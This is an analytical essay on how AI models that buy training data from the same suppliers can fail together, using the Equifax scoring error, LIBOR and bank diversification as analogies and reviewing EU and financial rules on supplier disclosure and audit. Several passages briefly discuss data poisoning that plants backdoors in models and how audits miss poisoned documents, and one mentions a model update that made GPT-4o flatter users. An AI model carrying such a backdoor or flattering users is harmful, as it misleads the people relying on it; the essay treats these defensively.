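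In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed the negligence claim in the class action against Equifax but allowed the claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to continue (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). That law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Equifax argued that the requirement did not apply to credit scores and that a technical fault was not willful misconduct. The judge did not dismiss the case on either ground.

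In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, which the plaintiffs' lawyers call the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Equifax still denies breaking the law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval on August 17, and the final hearing is set for January 22, 2027. Lawyers' fees and costs come out of the same fund, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), so if all four million people claimed, each would get less than $25.

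### Correcting a number and correcting a model

Once Equifax had fixed its code, the next score it calculated was correct. Similarly, when an administrator corrects an error in a published interest rate, every user gets the correct number at once. A trained model, however, keeps what it learned from bad data until its developer retrains or replaces it.

Equifax made another coding error in March 2022 that was more like a fault in a model, because its effects outlasted the fix. The error inserted duplicate records of disputed debts into 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on April 12, but it did not finish removing the stored duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 more, some of which may have dated back to January 2020. A developer cannot open a model and delete a wrong formula the way Equifax could find and delete a duplicate record.

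Developers have faster options than training a new model from scratch. They can train the existing model further on correct examples, filter its answers, or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Returning to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the fault, and if a supplier's mistake has been in the data for a year, several versions may share it. People who downloaded an open model will keep the faulty copy unless they replace it.

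When several models share a fault, each developer has to repair its own model. If four developers bought a bad answer key, the supplier can correct it, but the correction only protects models that haven't trained on the key yet. Each of the four developers must still find out about the error, test whether its model learned it and decide what to do. One may fix its model within a week while another never hears of the problem.

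#### Finding the people affected

Correcting past decisions was slow even in the Equifax case. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, reminded them in *Equifax Coding Error* (June 2022) that they had to correct wrong credit data and reassess loans they had already made. Equifax offered to cover the cost if lenders reduced borrowers' interest rates. Dozens of lenders and insurers did so, and the Pennsylvania settlement let them claim the money back until the end of 2024.

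This was possible because Equifax could work out who had been affected. It recalculated the scores without the error and compared them with those it had sent out, and the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses this comparison to define the class. To do the same, an AI developer would have to train a second model without the faulty data and put users' old questions, many of which it may have deleted, to both models. The comparison would also be unreliable, because some differences in the answers would come from random variation between training runs rather than from the supplier's data.

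#### What is easier to undo in AI

Replacing LIBOR was much harder than correcting it. Twelve years passed between the Barclays fine and the end of LIBOR, partly because so many contracts named it. In March 2022 Congress passed a law to replace LIBOR in contracts that specified no workable alternative. AI developers, by contrast, can change data suppliers with their next order, as Scale AI's customers did.

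A bad dataset also spreads more slowly than a bad rate or score. From March 17 onward, Equifax's error could affect every lender that used the server. Developers train and release models at different times, so a faulty dataset might enter one company's model in spring and another's in autumn. If the first company discovers the fault and reports it to the supplier, the second can avoid it. A planted backdoor is an exception, because the attacker chooses when to use it.

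LIBOR entered contracts unchanged, so if the rate was one basis point too high, every borrower whose contract used it paid one basis point too much. Equifax's error affected credit scores less directly, because a wrong date changed only some of the attributes used to calculate a score, and a lender might weigh that score along with the applicant's income and debts. A supplier's data affects an AI model even less directly, because developers mix it with other training material.

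LIBOR is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an ordinary mistake in training data would do. The Equifax error, which left most scores unchanged, is a better guide. Neither case resembles a faulty automatic grader, whose effect grows during training.

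## Buying and training so that models fail differently

Suppose ten AI models depend on one data supplier, which has a 2% chance each year of delivering a serious fault that gets past every developer's checks. All ten models then have a 2% chance of failing together each year. If two independent suppliers with the same fault rate serve five models each, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the chance that all ten fail drops to 2% of 2%, or 0.04%.

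Now suppose every developer buys from both suppliers and mixes their data. If a serious mistake by one supplier is enough to make a model fail, all ten models fail whenever either supplier makes one, which has a probability of 3.96%.

| How the ten models get their data | Average number of failures a year | Chance that five or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier serves all ten | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
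| Two suppliers serve five each | 0.2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| All ten mix both suppliers' data, and either fault is enough | 0.396 | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| All ten mix both suppliers' data, and only both faults together are enough | 0.004 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Splitting the models between suppliers makes a total failure much rarer, but it almost doubles the chance that at least half of them fail. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the split cuts average damage from 2 units a year to 1.02. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the average stays the same.

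Mixing data from several suppliers can be the best arrangement or the worst, depending on the fault. One supplier's mild preference for confident answers may disappear among another's more cautious ones, but a backdoor probably won't, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create one no matter how much clean data a model is trained on.

The suppliers also have to be independent. If a tenth of each supplier's faults come from a cause that affects both, such as a shared pool of contractors, the split leaves a 0.23% chance that all ten models fail, about six times the figure in the table.

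### Diversified banks that fail together

Economists have studied the same problem in banking. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes systemic crises more likely. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) examined the resulting conflict between the assets each bank prefers to hold and the distribution of assets across banks that best protects the system.

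An invented example shows how both effects can occur at once. Two banks can each survive a loss of up to 20%. Each of two assets independently has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%. If each bank holds a different asset, each has an 11% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1.21%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it survives a 30% loss on one asset, because it loses only 15% of its money. It fails only if both assets lose value or one loses 80%, which reduces its chance of failing to about 3%. But because the banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1.21% to about 3%.

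Wagner concludes that full diversification is no longer desirable when a systemic crisis costs more than the individual failures combined, and that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low. In the example, mixing does more harm than good if both banks failing together adds an extra cost of more than nine times that of one bank's failure.

Mixing training data from many suppliers dilutes small faults but spreads severe ones. A developer that buys this way may therefore get a better model, but one that is more likely to fail together with its rivals' models. The developer also can't arrange on its own to use different suppliers from its rivals, because it doesn't know where they buy.

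### When retraining on the same data helps

Cohen and colleagues consider the case where only one dataset is available. They call a learning method monoculture robust if it can produce several models from one dataset that are each accurate and fail together about as rarely as models trained on separate datasets. They measure joint failure by the conjunctive error, the probability that every model is wrong on the same input. The weaker version of the guarantee averages this probability over all inputs. The stronger version limits it for a particular input, such as one loan applicant, because the average can be low even if every model rejects that person.

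Two models trained on the same data can still differ, because each training run has its own random seed. Some errors come from an unlucky seed, and training again with a new seed will often remove them. Others come from the dataset and appear with nearly every seed.

The paper's main positive result concerns methods that are replicable on each input, meaning that the same seed nearly always gives the same answer even when the dataset changes. This sounds like the opposite of diversity. But if a seed's answer hardly depends on the dataset, most errors must come from the seed, so a fresh seed gives a fresh chance of being right. Let q be the probability that one model is wrong on an input, and ρ the probability that changing the dataset changes the answer. (This ρ is not the error correlation.) For all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k models trained on the same data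 are all wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Five copies of one model would all be wrong 5% of the time.

However, such methods need a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each model a separate dataset is more practical when the number of models is far below 1/ρ², unless the developer wants replicability for its own sake.

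Repeating only the last stage of training may not help either. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that no later training removes, and nothing else causes errors. If five developers share a base model, the chance that they all fail on the affected questions is 10%. If each had its own base model, the chance would be 0.001%.

### When only more data helps

Retraining can't restore information that the dataset never contained. In the earlier lending example, a random dataset of 1,000 people had a 37% chance of missing a group of reliable borrowers who made up one in 1,000 of the population. Cohen and colleagues use a rare group like this to explain their lower bound. If the group's share is p, a random dataset of N people misses it with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 1,000, it takes about 4,600 people to bring that probability below 1% and about 6,900 to bring it below 0.1%.

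Even if lenders' models make different predictions about the kinds of applicant missing from their data, a handful of accurate models can together cover only a small part of what is missing. Each model stays accurate only if it approves few kinds of applicant without evidence, since most such approvals would be wrong.

Sharing data also has a benefit in this example. If the five lenders pool their separate datasets and all train on the same 5,000 records, the chance that all five reject the group stays at 0.7%, but the average number of lenders that reject it falls from 1.8 to 0.03. These figures assume that a model can learn from a single example. A supplier that knows which group is missing can do better by looking for its members, since the lower bound applies to people picked at random.

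The theory assumes that every label is correct, so it covers missing data, not wrong labels. If an answer key is wrong, training on it again with new random seeds will mostly teach the model the same wrong answer.

### Holding back part of a purchase

A developer can check a delivery of data by dividing it in two, training a small model on each part and looking at the questions on which the models disagree. It should divide the data by batch or by worker, because a random division would put some of any bad tasks in both parts. If a careless subcontractor wrote only the third week's tasks, for example, dividing by batch would mean that the fault affected only one model. Once the data has passed, the developer can train its main model on all of it, so the check adds a delay and two small training runs.

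The main weakness is that both parts come from the same supplier. If its guidelines tell every lawyer to leave out caveats, both models will learn to do the same, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. The direct evidence is also discouraging. In the earlier test by Gorbett and colleagues, training models on separate halves of a dataset hardly reduced the correlation between their errors.

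Developers could still protect themselves as a group from isolated mistakes by permanently holding back some of the data they buy. If four developers buy the same 500 tasks and each trains on an independently chosen random half, a bad answer key has only a one in 16 chance of reaching all four. But each developer would have paid for 250 tasks it didn't use.

### Training with and without one supplier

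Many developers already test new data on small models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes short training runs for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, in which half the data comes from the existing mixture and half from the new source. This large share makes the new source's effect much easier to see than it would be in the finished model. The company also watches for sudden jumps in the model's prediction error to find bad batches.

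Comparing suppliers at full scale is prohibitively expensive because it requires a complete training run for each, but small runs can mislead. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a public web dataset with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original looked better at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes during training), and the version with fewer duplicates looked better at a slightly higher one. A developer could have rejected either dataset because of a setting unrelated to its quality.

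Their remedy is to train the small model with a very low learning rate. Its ranking of 23 ways of preparing data then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned model eight times its size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) likewise found that the choice of data usually affects small and large models in similar ways, even when the large model takes 175 times as much computation to train, but that the effects can differ if the small model is much too small.

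These studies tested whether small models can identify the better dataset overall. A fault in one supplier's data may leave the overall ranking unchanged, so the trial also needs a test on that supplier's subject. If bad contract data raises a model's error rate on contracts from 5% to 10%, a test of 500 contract questions should show about 50 mistakes instead of 25. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but results also vary between training runs, so the developer should repeat them. A small model may also be too weak to find a shortcut that a larger model would exploit in a practice task, in which case the trial would miss the fault in the task's grader.

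The same trial could reveal a shared supplier. A developer could check whether adding the new data makes its model's mistakes coincide more often with those of a rival's public model. If they do so on the supplier's subject, with no improvement in accuracy, that would suggest the rival's model was trained on similar material. No published study has tried this with commercial data.

### Planting questions with known answers

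A buyer can include questions it already knows the answers to in an order, without telling the supplier. If an order of 5,000 questions includes 100 of these, the buyer spends 2% of its budget on answers it doesn't need and gets an estimate of the supplier's error rate. Some could be questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a recognisable way. A contractor who gives the same wrong answer has probably used a chatbot.

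Planted faults can also test the buyer's own filters. Suppose a buyer adds 50 faulty tasks to a dataset, and its filter catches 40 of them along with 200 real faults. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, the dataset had about 250 real faults, and about 50 remain. This assumption is the method's main weakness, because people plant the kinds of fault they already know about. They would not think to plant faults that come from a taste shared by the supplier's experts and the buyer's own staff.

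The correct answers used to test a model should come from calculation or from people outside the supplier. *propella-1* (2026) describes models that label documents so that developers can select training data, and tests them by their agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The paper warns that its models and Gemini may share the same biases, so high agreement could hide errors that a human check would find.

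Gorbett and colleagues test for shared errors without an answer key. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were.

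This method works poorly on the faults a supplier is most likely to spread. Suppose two models learned from the bad answer key to calculate 8.3% for the company in the earlier example, which grew 10% a year. Both will wrongly reject the claim that growth was above 9% and wrongly accept the claim that it was below 9%, without contradicting themselves.

### Removing a supplier's contribution

If a developer records which supplier and batch each training example came from, it can later retrain without the faulty data. Keeping the records is cheap, but retraining can be very expensive. Methods that try to make a finished model forget something are cheaper than retraining but less reliable. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) found in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that two such methods damaged related knowledge about as fast as they removed their target. In another test, fewer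 than ten steps of further training brought back what a model had supposedly forgotten.

Several research groups have therefore built models whose parts correspond to separate sources. For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on public data and gave each additional dataset its own module. They trained each module separately, alongside the unchanged public model, so that the modules would work together. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

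This separation lowered accuracy somewhat. With four datasets, the modular model scored 47.8 on average across a set of benchmarks, while a model trained jointly on all the data, using about twice the computation, scored 51.5. When the joint model was limited to the same computation as the modular one, and so to half the data, it scored 46.3.

Ghosal and colleagues give each source its own small selection of neurons from a pool, rather than a full module. The model's other neurons are shared and active for every document. If a fact appears in only one source, training on everything else keeps disturbing it in the shared neurons but disturbs it much less in that source's selection, so the model comes to store the fact there, and switching off the selection removes it.

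Researchers trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source. When they switched off an article, the model lost the facts found only there and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. The model did as well as an ordinary model of the same size on four general benchmarks.

Keeping the facts that suppliers share is useful, but it also limits what switching off a supplier can remove. Switching off a supplier should remove a wrong formula that appears in only that supplier's key. But if three suppliers' experts all believe the same wrong formula, the model will probably keep it in the shared neurons, and switching off one supplier won't help. Ghosal and colleagues tested only pretraining, and the developer has to define the sources before training begins.

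Much of what suppliers sell is used in post-training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) applied the modular approach to this stage, with separate modules for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. A developer can replace one module and retrain only the small component that chooses between modules. The combined model scored 49.1 on average, against 50.5 for a model that repeated most of its training on all the data together.

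But each of these modules covers a subject, so if two suppliers sell mathematics tasks, a developer would have to retrain the whole mathematics module to remove one supplier's data. Reinforcement learning also changes parts of the model that all the modules share, and Morrison and colleagues average those parts when they combine the modules. Some of a supplier's influence could therefore remain after the module trained on its tasks is removed.

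Removable modules could shorten a shared failure from months to days once somebody has found the cause, but they don't prevent it. They also make it easy to compare a full-size model's answers with and without one supplier's data, which could help find the cause. All the published tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Choosing a second model by its mistakes

A company that uses AI models can't control how developers train them, but it can choose which model checks another's work. Choosing a checker from a different model family is unreliable, since doing so barely reduced the number of false claims that both models accepted. The specific pair matters far more. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, both models accepted 0.5% of false claims in the best pair and 29% in the worst.

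Suppose a company has 1,000 past yes-or-no cases with verified answers, and its main model is wrong on 50 of them. The company tests two candidates for a second model.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it gets wrong | 40 | 70 |
| Cases both it and the main model get wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Main model's mistakes that it exposes | 20 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Disagreements that staff must review | 30 | 96 |

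Model X is more accurate, but Model Y is the better check. Model Y also makes three times as much work for the reviewers, on top of the work of verifying the past cases and the cost of running two models on every new one. Using the second model only when the first is unavailable would be cheaper, but it would not catch a confident wrong answer.

The measurements go out of date whenever either developer updates its model, and the update may include data from a supplier that the other already uses. Past cases also provide little evidence about rare failures, since two models with the same backdoor could look independent on all 1,000 cases.

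### The cost in accuracy

Using different suppliers can require a developer to use worse data. Suppose the supplier with a 2% fault rate is the best available. Moving five of the ten models to an alternative with a 6% fault rate raises the expected number of failures from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, but lowers the chance that all ten fail from 2% to 0.12%. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the move reduces expected damage only if the second supplier's fault rate is below about 5.8%. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, moving models to any supplier with a higher fault rate increases expected damage.

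Cohen and colleagues argue that maximizing each model's accuracy is not the only way to make a system reliable. Building on an earlier theorem, they show that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can have a lower guaranteed upper limit on joint failure than two copies of one model trained on all of it. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong 4% of the time and a model trained on half of it is wrong 6% of the time. If two developers use the same full-data model, both are wrong 4% of the time. If each uses a different half-data model and the error correlation is 0.3, both are wrong about 2% of the time. With these error rates, the split reduces joint failures as long as the correlation is below about 0.65.

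The theorem assumes that some available rule fits all the data perfectly, which is rarely true of the work experts do for data suppliers. Without that assumption, the two models might make nearly all the same mistakes, and the split would only make both worse.

When the split works, someone who consults both models is less likely to get two wrong answers, but someone who uses only one gets a wrong answer 6% of the time instead of 4%. Developers compete mainly on how well their own models perform, so they have little reason to accept a higher error rate for the sake of people who also consult a rival's model. Trial runs and planted questions are easier to justify, because they help a developer find faults in its own data whether or not other developers bought the same data.

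## Audit, disclosure and supervision of data suppliers

In the earlier example, ten models depend on one data supplier with a 2% chance of a serious fault each year. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage is 2 units a year. When one developer moves to a separate, equally reliable supplier, expected damage falls to about 1.65 units. If the customers of all the failed models share the damage equally, only half of that gain, about 0.18 units, goes to the developer that moved and its customers. The other half goes to its nine rivals' customers. If moving costs the developer 0.25 units, it will stay where it is, although its move would benefit the whole group by more than that.

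The developer also can't tell whether switching suppliers would increase or reduce its overlap with rivals, because it doesn't know what they buy. OpenAI and Google both left Scale AI, and both are now customers of Mercor. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar problem among financial firms that build on the same few AI models. Each firm shares a dependency with the others that it can't see alone or remove with its own controls.

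Only someone with access to every developer's records could see which data suppliers they share, and developers may not act to benefit their rivals' customers unless a rule requires it or someone pays them to. Several existing laws and standards are relevant to the problem, though most were written for other purposes.

### What the EU makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Claude, to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover data used in both pretraining and post-training, including bought data. But the duty falls on model providers, not their data suppliers, and providers can leave most suppliers unnamed.

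| What the developer used | What it must make public |
|---|---|
| An archive licensed from its owner | That it has such licenses, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio |
| Another private dataset from a third party | The dataset's name if the public already knows it, otherwise a general description |
| Answers or labels that it paid people to produce | A description in words, with no supplier's name |
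| Text generated by another company's AI model | The model's name, if the model is on the market |

The Commission asks for little detail about licensed archives because their owners signed the contracts and already know their data is used. That makes sense for copyright, the summary's main concern, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether two models were trained on the same archive. Disclosures about other private datasets can confirm a name that is already known but will seldom reveal a new one. The summary has no separate entry for reinforcement-learning environments, and developers can keep the proportions of their data mixture secret.

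The entry for machine-written text is more useful, because it can reveal an AI model that acts as a shared supplier.

### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company obtained private datasets from third parties but gives "N/A" where it could have listed them. It attributes human-made data to OpenAI and "our vendors". It names three of OpenAI's own models as sources of synthetic data and says the company also used third-party models, which it doesn't name.

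Anthropic identifies its sources of synthetic data only by type of model, such as large language models. It includes preference data in its description of the training text, but its entry for other sources mentions only physical texts that it acquired. The company's system card discloses that data work platforms supply people's judgments, but the summary does not. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, xAI reports using all six of the template's categories of source for Grok 4.5. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would therefore look the same whether the companies shared every supplier of private data or none.

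Compliance has improved since the start of 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that it had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to lack a required one. The lab graded the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

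The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2. It can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Stricter enforcement would get developers to supply missing summaries and clarify vague answers, but a developer could complete every field correctly without naming any company that sold it human-made data.

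A California law in force since January 2026 requires more disclosure. A developer's public summary must include the sources or owners of its datasets and state whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. However, the summary only has to be high-level, so developers may be able to describe their sources in general categories.

Longer disclosures can also be uninformative. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify the annual reports of companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, and 12.2% mentioned AI risks from third parties or the supply chain. But only 4.3% had passages that described both a specific mechanism of AI risk and concrete measures against it. Lawmakers who want to know about shared suppliers will have to ask for names, dates and quantities, since almost any developer could truthfully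 write that it works with a range of data partners.

### Ingredient lists for models

When a supplier admits to a fault, a developer needs to know which of its models were trained on the faulty data. Food manufacturers can tell which products contain a faulty ingredient because they record the batch number of every ingredient. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes how, in a recall, a manufacturer traces contamination to a batch and informs the supplier, who can then warn every other manufacturer that received the same batch.

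Programmers already use two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, to list the components of software. Both now have fields for a model's training datasets, including their origin, license and integrity. To check integrity, a program computes a short code called a hash from a file, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. If a supplier announced that its March batch contained a bad answer key, a developer that kept these lists could search them for the batch's hash and find every listed model trained on it. But a hash can't reveal changes an intruder made to the data before the supplier computed it.

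Both formats are voluntary, and a developer can keep its lists private. The formats help with suppliers' faults only if suppliers number their batches and record who wrote them, including any subcontractors. In the United States, a community group under the cybersecurity agency CISA is working out which fields the lists need for AI systems. A British project called TAIBOM aims to cover everything from training data to a system's outputs, but when Sheh and Geappen wrote in 2025, it dealt only with single neural networks.

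There is little evidence of adoption. The nearest figure is for model cards, simpler documents that describe a model's purpose and performance. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It found that only 44.2% of models had a card. Large commercial developers may well keep better internal records, but outsiders can't check.

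### Who has to hear about a fault

If one of four buyers finds a bad answer key and tells the supplier, the AI Act doesn't oblige the supplier to warn the other three. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the law reserves that term for outcomes such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's miscalculation of growth rates would not normally count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does therefore pursue developers, but only after something has gone wrong with a model.

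Another article of the act requires companies that supply components for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information they will provide. But a data supplier usually has a contract with the developer of the underlying model, not with the company that builds the hiring system. Shelby reports that under a provisional deal in May 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind would not start until December 2027.

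European data protection law requires a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. This rule would cover the theft of users' chats that a supplier was labeling for a developer, but not an error in an answer key.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. A company could use these channels to report a model's wrong answers, but it would rarely know that a data supplier had caused them.

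Developers can write a duty to report faults into their contracts, but this protects only those who insist on it. A developer that pays to find a fault may also prefer not to help its competitors. A law could instead require suppliers to notify every buyer of an affected batch within a few days. Suppliers already have the sales records and could send each notice without revealing who found the fault or who else bought the data. In the Equifax case, lenders learned of the error more than a month after the company had fixed it.

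### Suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators have gone further than AI regulators in supervising suppliers directly. A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators published rules for such companies in November 2024. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and in July Shelby wrote that commentators expected it to designate major AI and cloud companies.

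The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It lets EU authorities oversee the technology providers that the sector relies on most. Their first list of these providers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg. None was mainly a supplier of AI training data.

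Bloomberg's designation under DORA shows that a company can qualify as a critical provider by selling data. But banks use Bloomberg's data every day, while a finished model no longer needs its training data. DORA covers ongoing services, so it probably excludes a dataset that a developer buys once. The authorities also consider how easily customers could replace a provider, and Scale AI's customers replaced it quickly. So the authorities are more likely to designate an AI developer than a data supplier, and then ask the developer about its suppliers.

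Both regimes are also mainly concerned with services that stop working. Shelby warns that an AI model can remain available while its answers get worse, which he calls silent degradation. His example is a credit model that scores every application on time but becomes less accurate as the lender takes on a new type of customer. Because the model stays available, the lender doesn't record a failure. A fault in training data would probably go unrecorded for the same reason. Shelby proposes monitoring the accuracy of a model's outputs and deciding in advance what level of inaccuracy counts as a failure.

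#### What financial authorities say about common models and data

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that wide use of the same AI models and data sources could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that relying on a few providers of models and infrastructure could create systemic risk, and that many firms could misjudge the same risks if their models shared a weakness.

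These warnings support the general argument about correlated failure, but they concern the models and data that financial firms use, and only indirectly the companies that sell training data to AI developers. Shelby cites a survey which found that about three-quarters of UK financial firms already used AI in late 2024, though foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses.

US policymakers are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published 54 questions about AI in finance, including some on third-party providers and financial stability (Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, 2026).

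### Principles written for benchmarks

In 2013, after the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published 19 principles for organizations that run financial benchmarks. The principles do not cover training data, but several would also suit its suppliers.

| Subject | What IOSCO asks of a benchmark's administrator | A possible equivalent for a data supplier |
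|---|---|---|
| Governance | Take responsibility for the whole process and manage conflicts of interest | Separate the staff who sell training tasks from those who run public tests of AI models |
| Data sufficiency | Base the benchmark on enough data from a real market | Have enough experts answer each question independently, and tell buyers how many did |
| Audit | Appoint an independent auditor and keep records for five years | Let an outside expert re-mark a random sample, and record who wrote and approved each item |
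| Ending a product | Plan in writing for the day the benchmark stops | Plan how to withdraw a faulty dataset and reach everyone who bought it |

The governance principle is the easiest to apply, particularly to suppliers such as Mercor that publish benchmarks and sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. The data sufficiency principle is harder to apply because an interest rate can be based on actual loans, but there is no market evidence of which of two answers is more helpful. A buyer would still benefit from knowing that only one person had checked an answer.

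Data suppliers also need a plan for closing down. If a supplier goes bankrupt, its sales records could disappear, and nobody could then warn its buyers about a fault discovered later. A supplier could prevent this by depositing a copy of its records with an independent custodian.

### Reporting in confidence

Developers could report their suppliers to a supervisor instead of the public. Under DORA, financial firms must already keep a register of their contracts with technology providers and submit it to their supervisors. EU authorities used the combined registers to choose the 19 critical companies and published only the final list.

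The AI Office may not need a new law to do something similar. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers the provenance of their training data and to hand it over on request, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets. If "provenance" includes the names of suppliers, the office could request a list of suppliers from each of the 30 or so companies it has already contacted. These lists would leave out models that developers don't offer in the EU.

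A useful report would give each supplier's name, the hashes of the purchased files, the stage of training in which the developer used them and whether the purchase was exclusive. The supervisor could then calculate supplier reach directly. Matching hashes would show that two developers had bought the same file, without the supervisor seeing its contents. But changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so suppliers would also need to give each dataset a fixed identifier. To detect shared workers, the supervisor would have to ask suppliers about their subcontractors.

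The supervisor could publish totals, such as how many leading models the most widely used supplier reaches, and tell each developer privately how many of its rivals share its suppliers. A developer would then know whether changing suppliers would make its model more independent. It might still decide that the change isn't worth the cost, because half or more of the benefit could go to others. The supervisor could therefore pay outside experts to test all the models that share a supplier on the subjects that supplier covers. Such a test would help every developer's customers, but no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

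### Objections

Developers have good reason to keep their data purchases secret, as the labs' departure from Scale AI showed. Confidential reporting addresses most of this concern if the supervisor can keep the reports secure. Delaying disclosure would also help, because a list of purchases from two years ago would reveal little about a developer's current plans but could still help researchers test whether shared data makes models fail together.

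A public list of dependencies would also show attackers which supplier to break into, and this is a reason to publish totals instead of names. Cen and colleagues have already put their map of the AI supply chain online, and they write that tracing long chains of relationships often takes only seconds. Mercor's attackers struck without any official list. But the map omits most private contracts, so a complete list would be much more useful to an attacker. The supervisor's own database would become a target too, so it should hold hashes and identifiers but never the data itself.

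Compliance costs could strengthen the largest suppliers. If audits and reports cost $500,000 a year, a company with revenue of $2 billion, such as Mercor, would spend 0.025% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 10%. Official recognition of credit rating agencies helped keep three of them dominant for decades. Exempting small companies could leave some widely used suppliers unaudited, because one as small as Halluminate can serve most of the leading US labs. Regulators could require cheap measures, such as batch records and fault notices, from every supplier and reserve audits for those that serve many developers. Developers, which are fewer and richer, could do most of the reporting and share the cost of auditing a small supplier they all use.

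Official approval of a data supplier may lead buyers to check less for themselves, as some investors did when regulators treated credit ratings as a measure of safety. An audit can't justify that much trust. If an auditor re-marks 300 of a dataset's 5,000 tasks and finds no faults, almost 50 faulty tasks could still remain. An auditor who reads 1,000 documents out of a million has only a 22% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. Supervisors should therefore not issue certificates or grades. They could publish how many items the auditor examined, which kinds of fault they looked for and how many they found, so that buyers know which tests they still have to run themselves.
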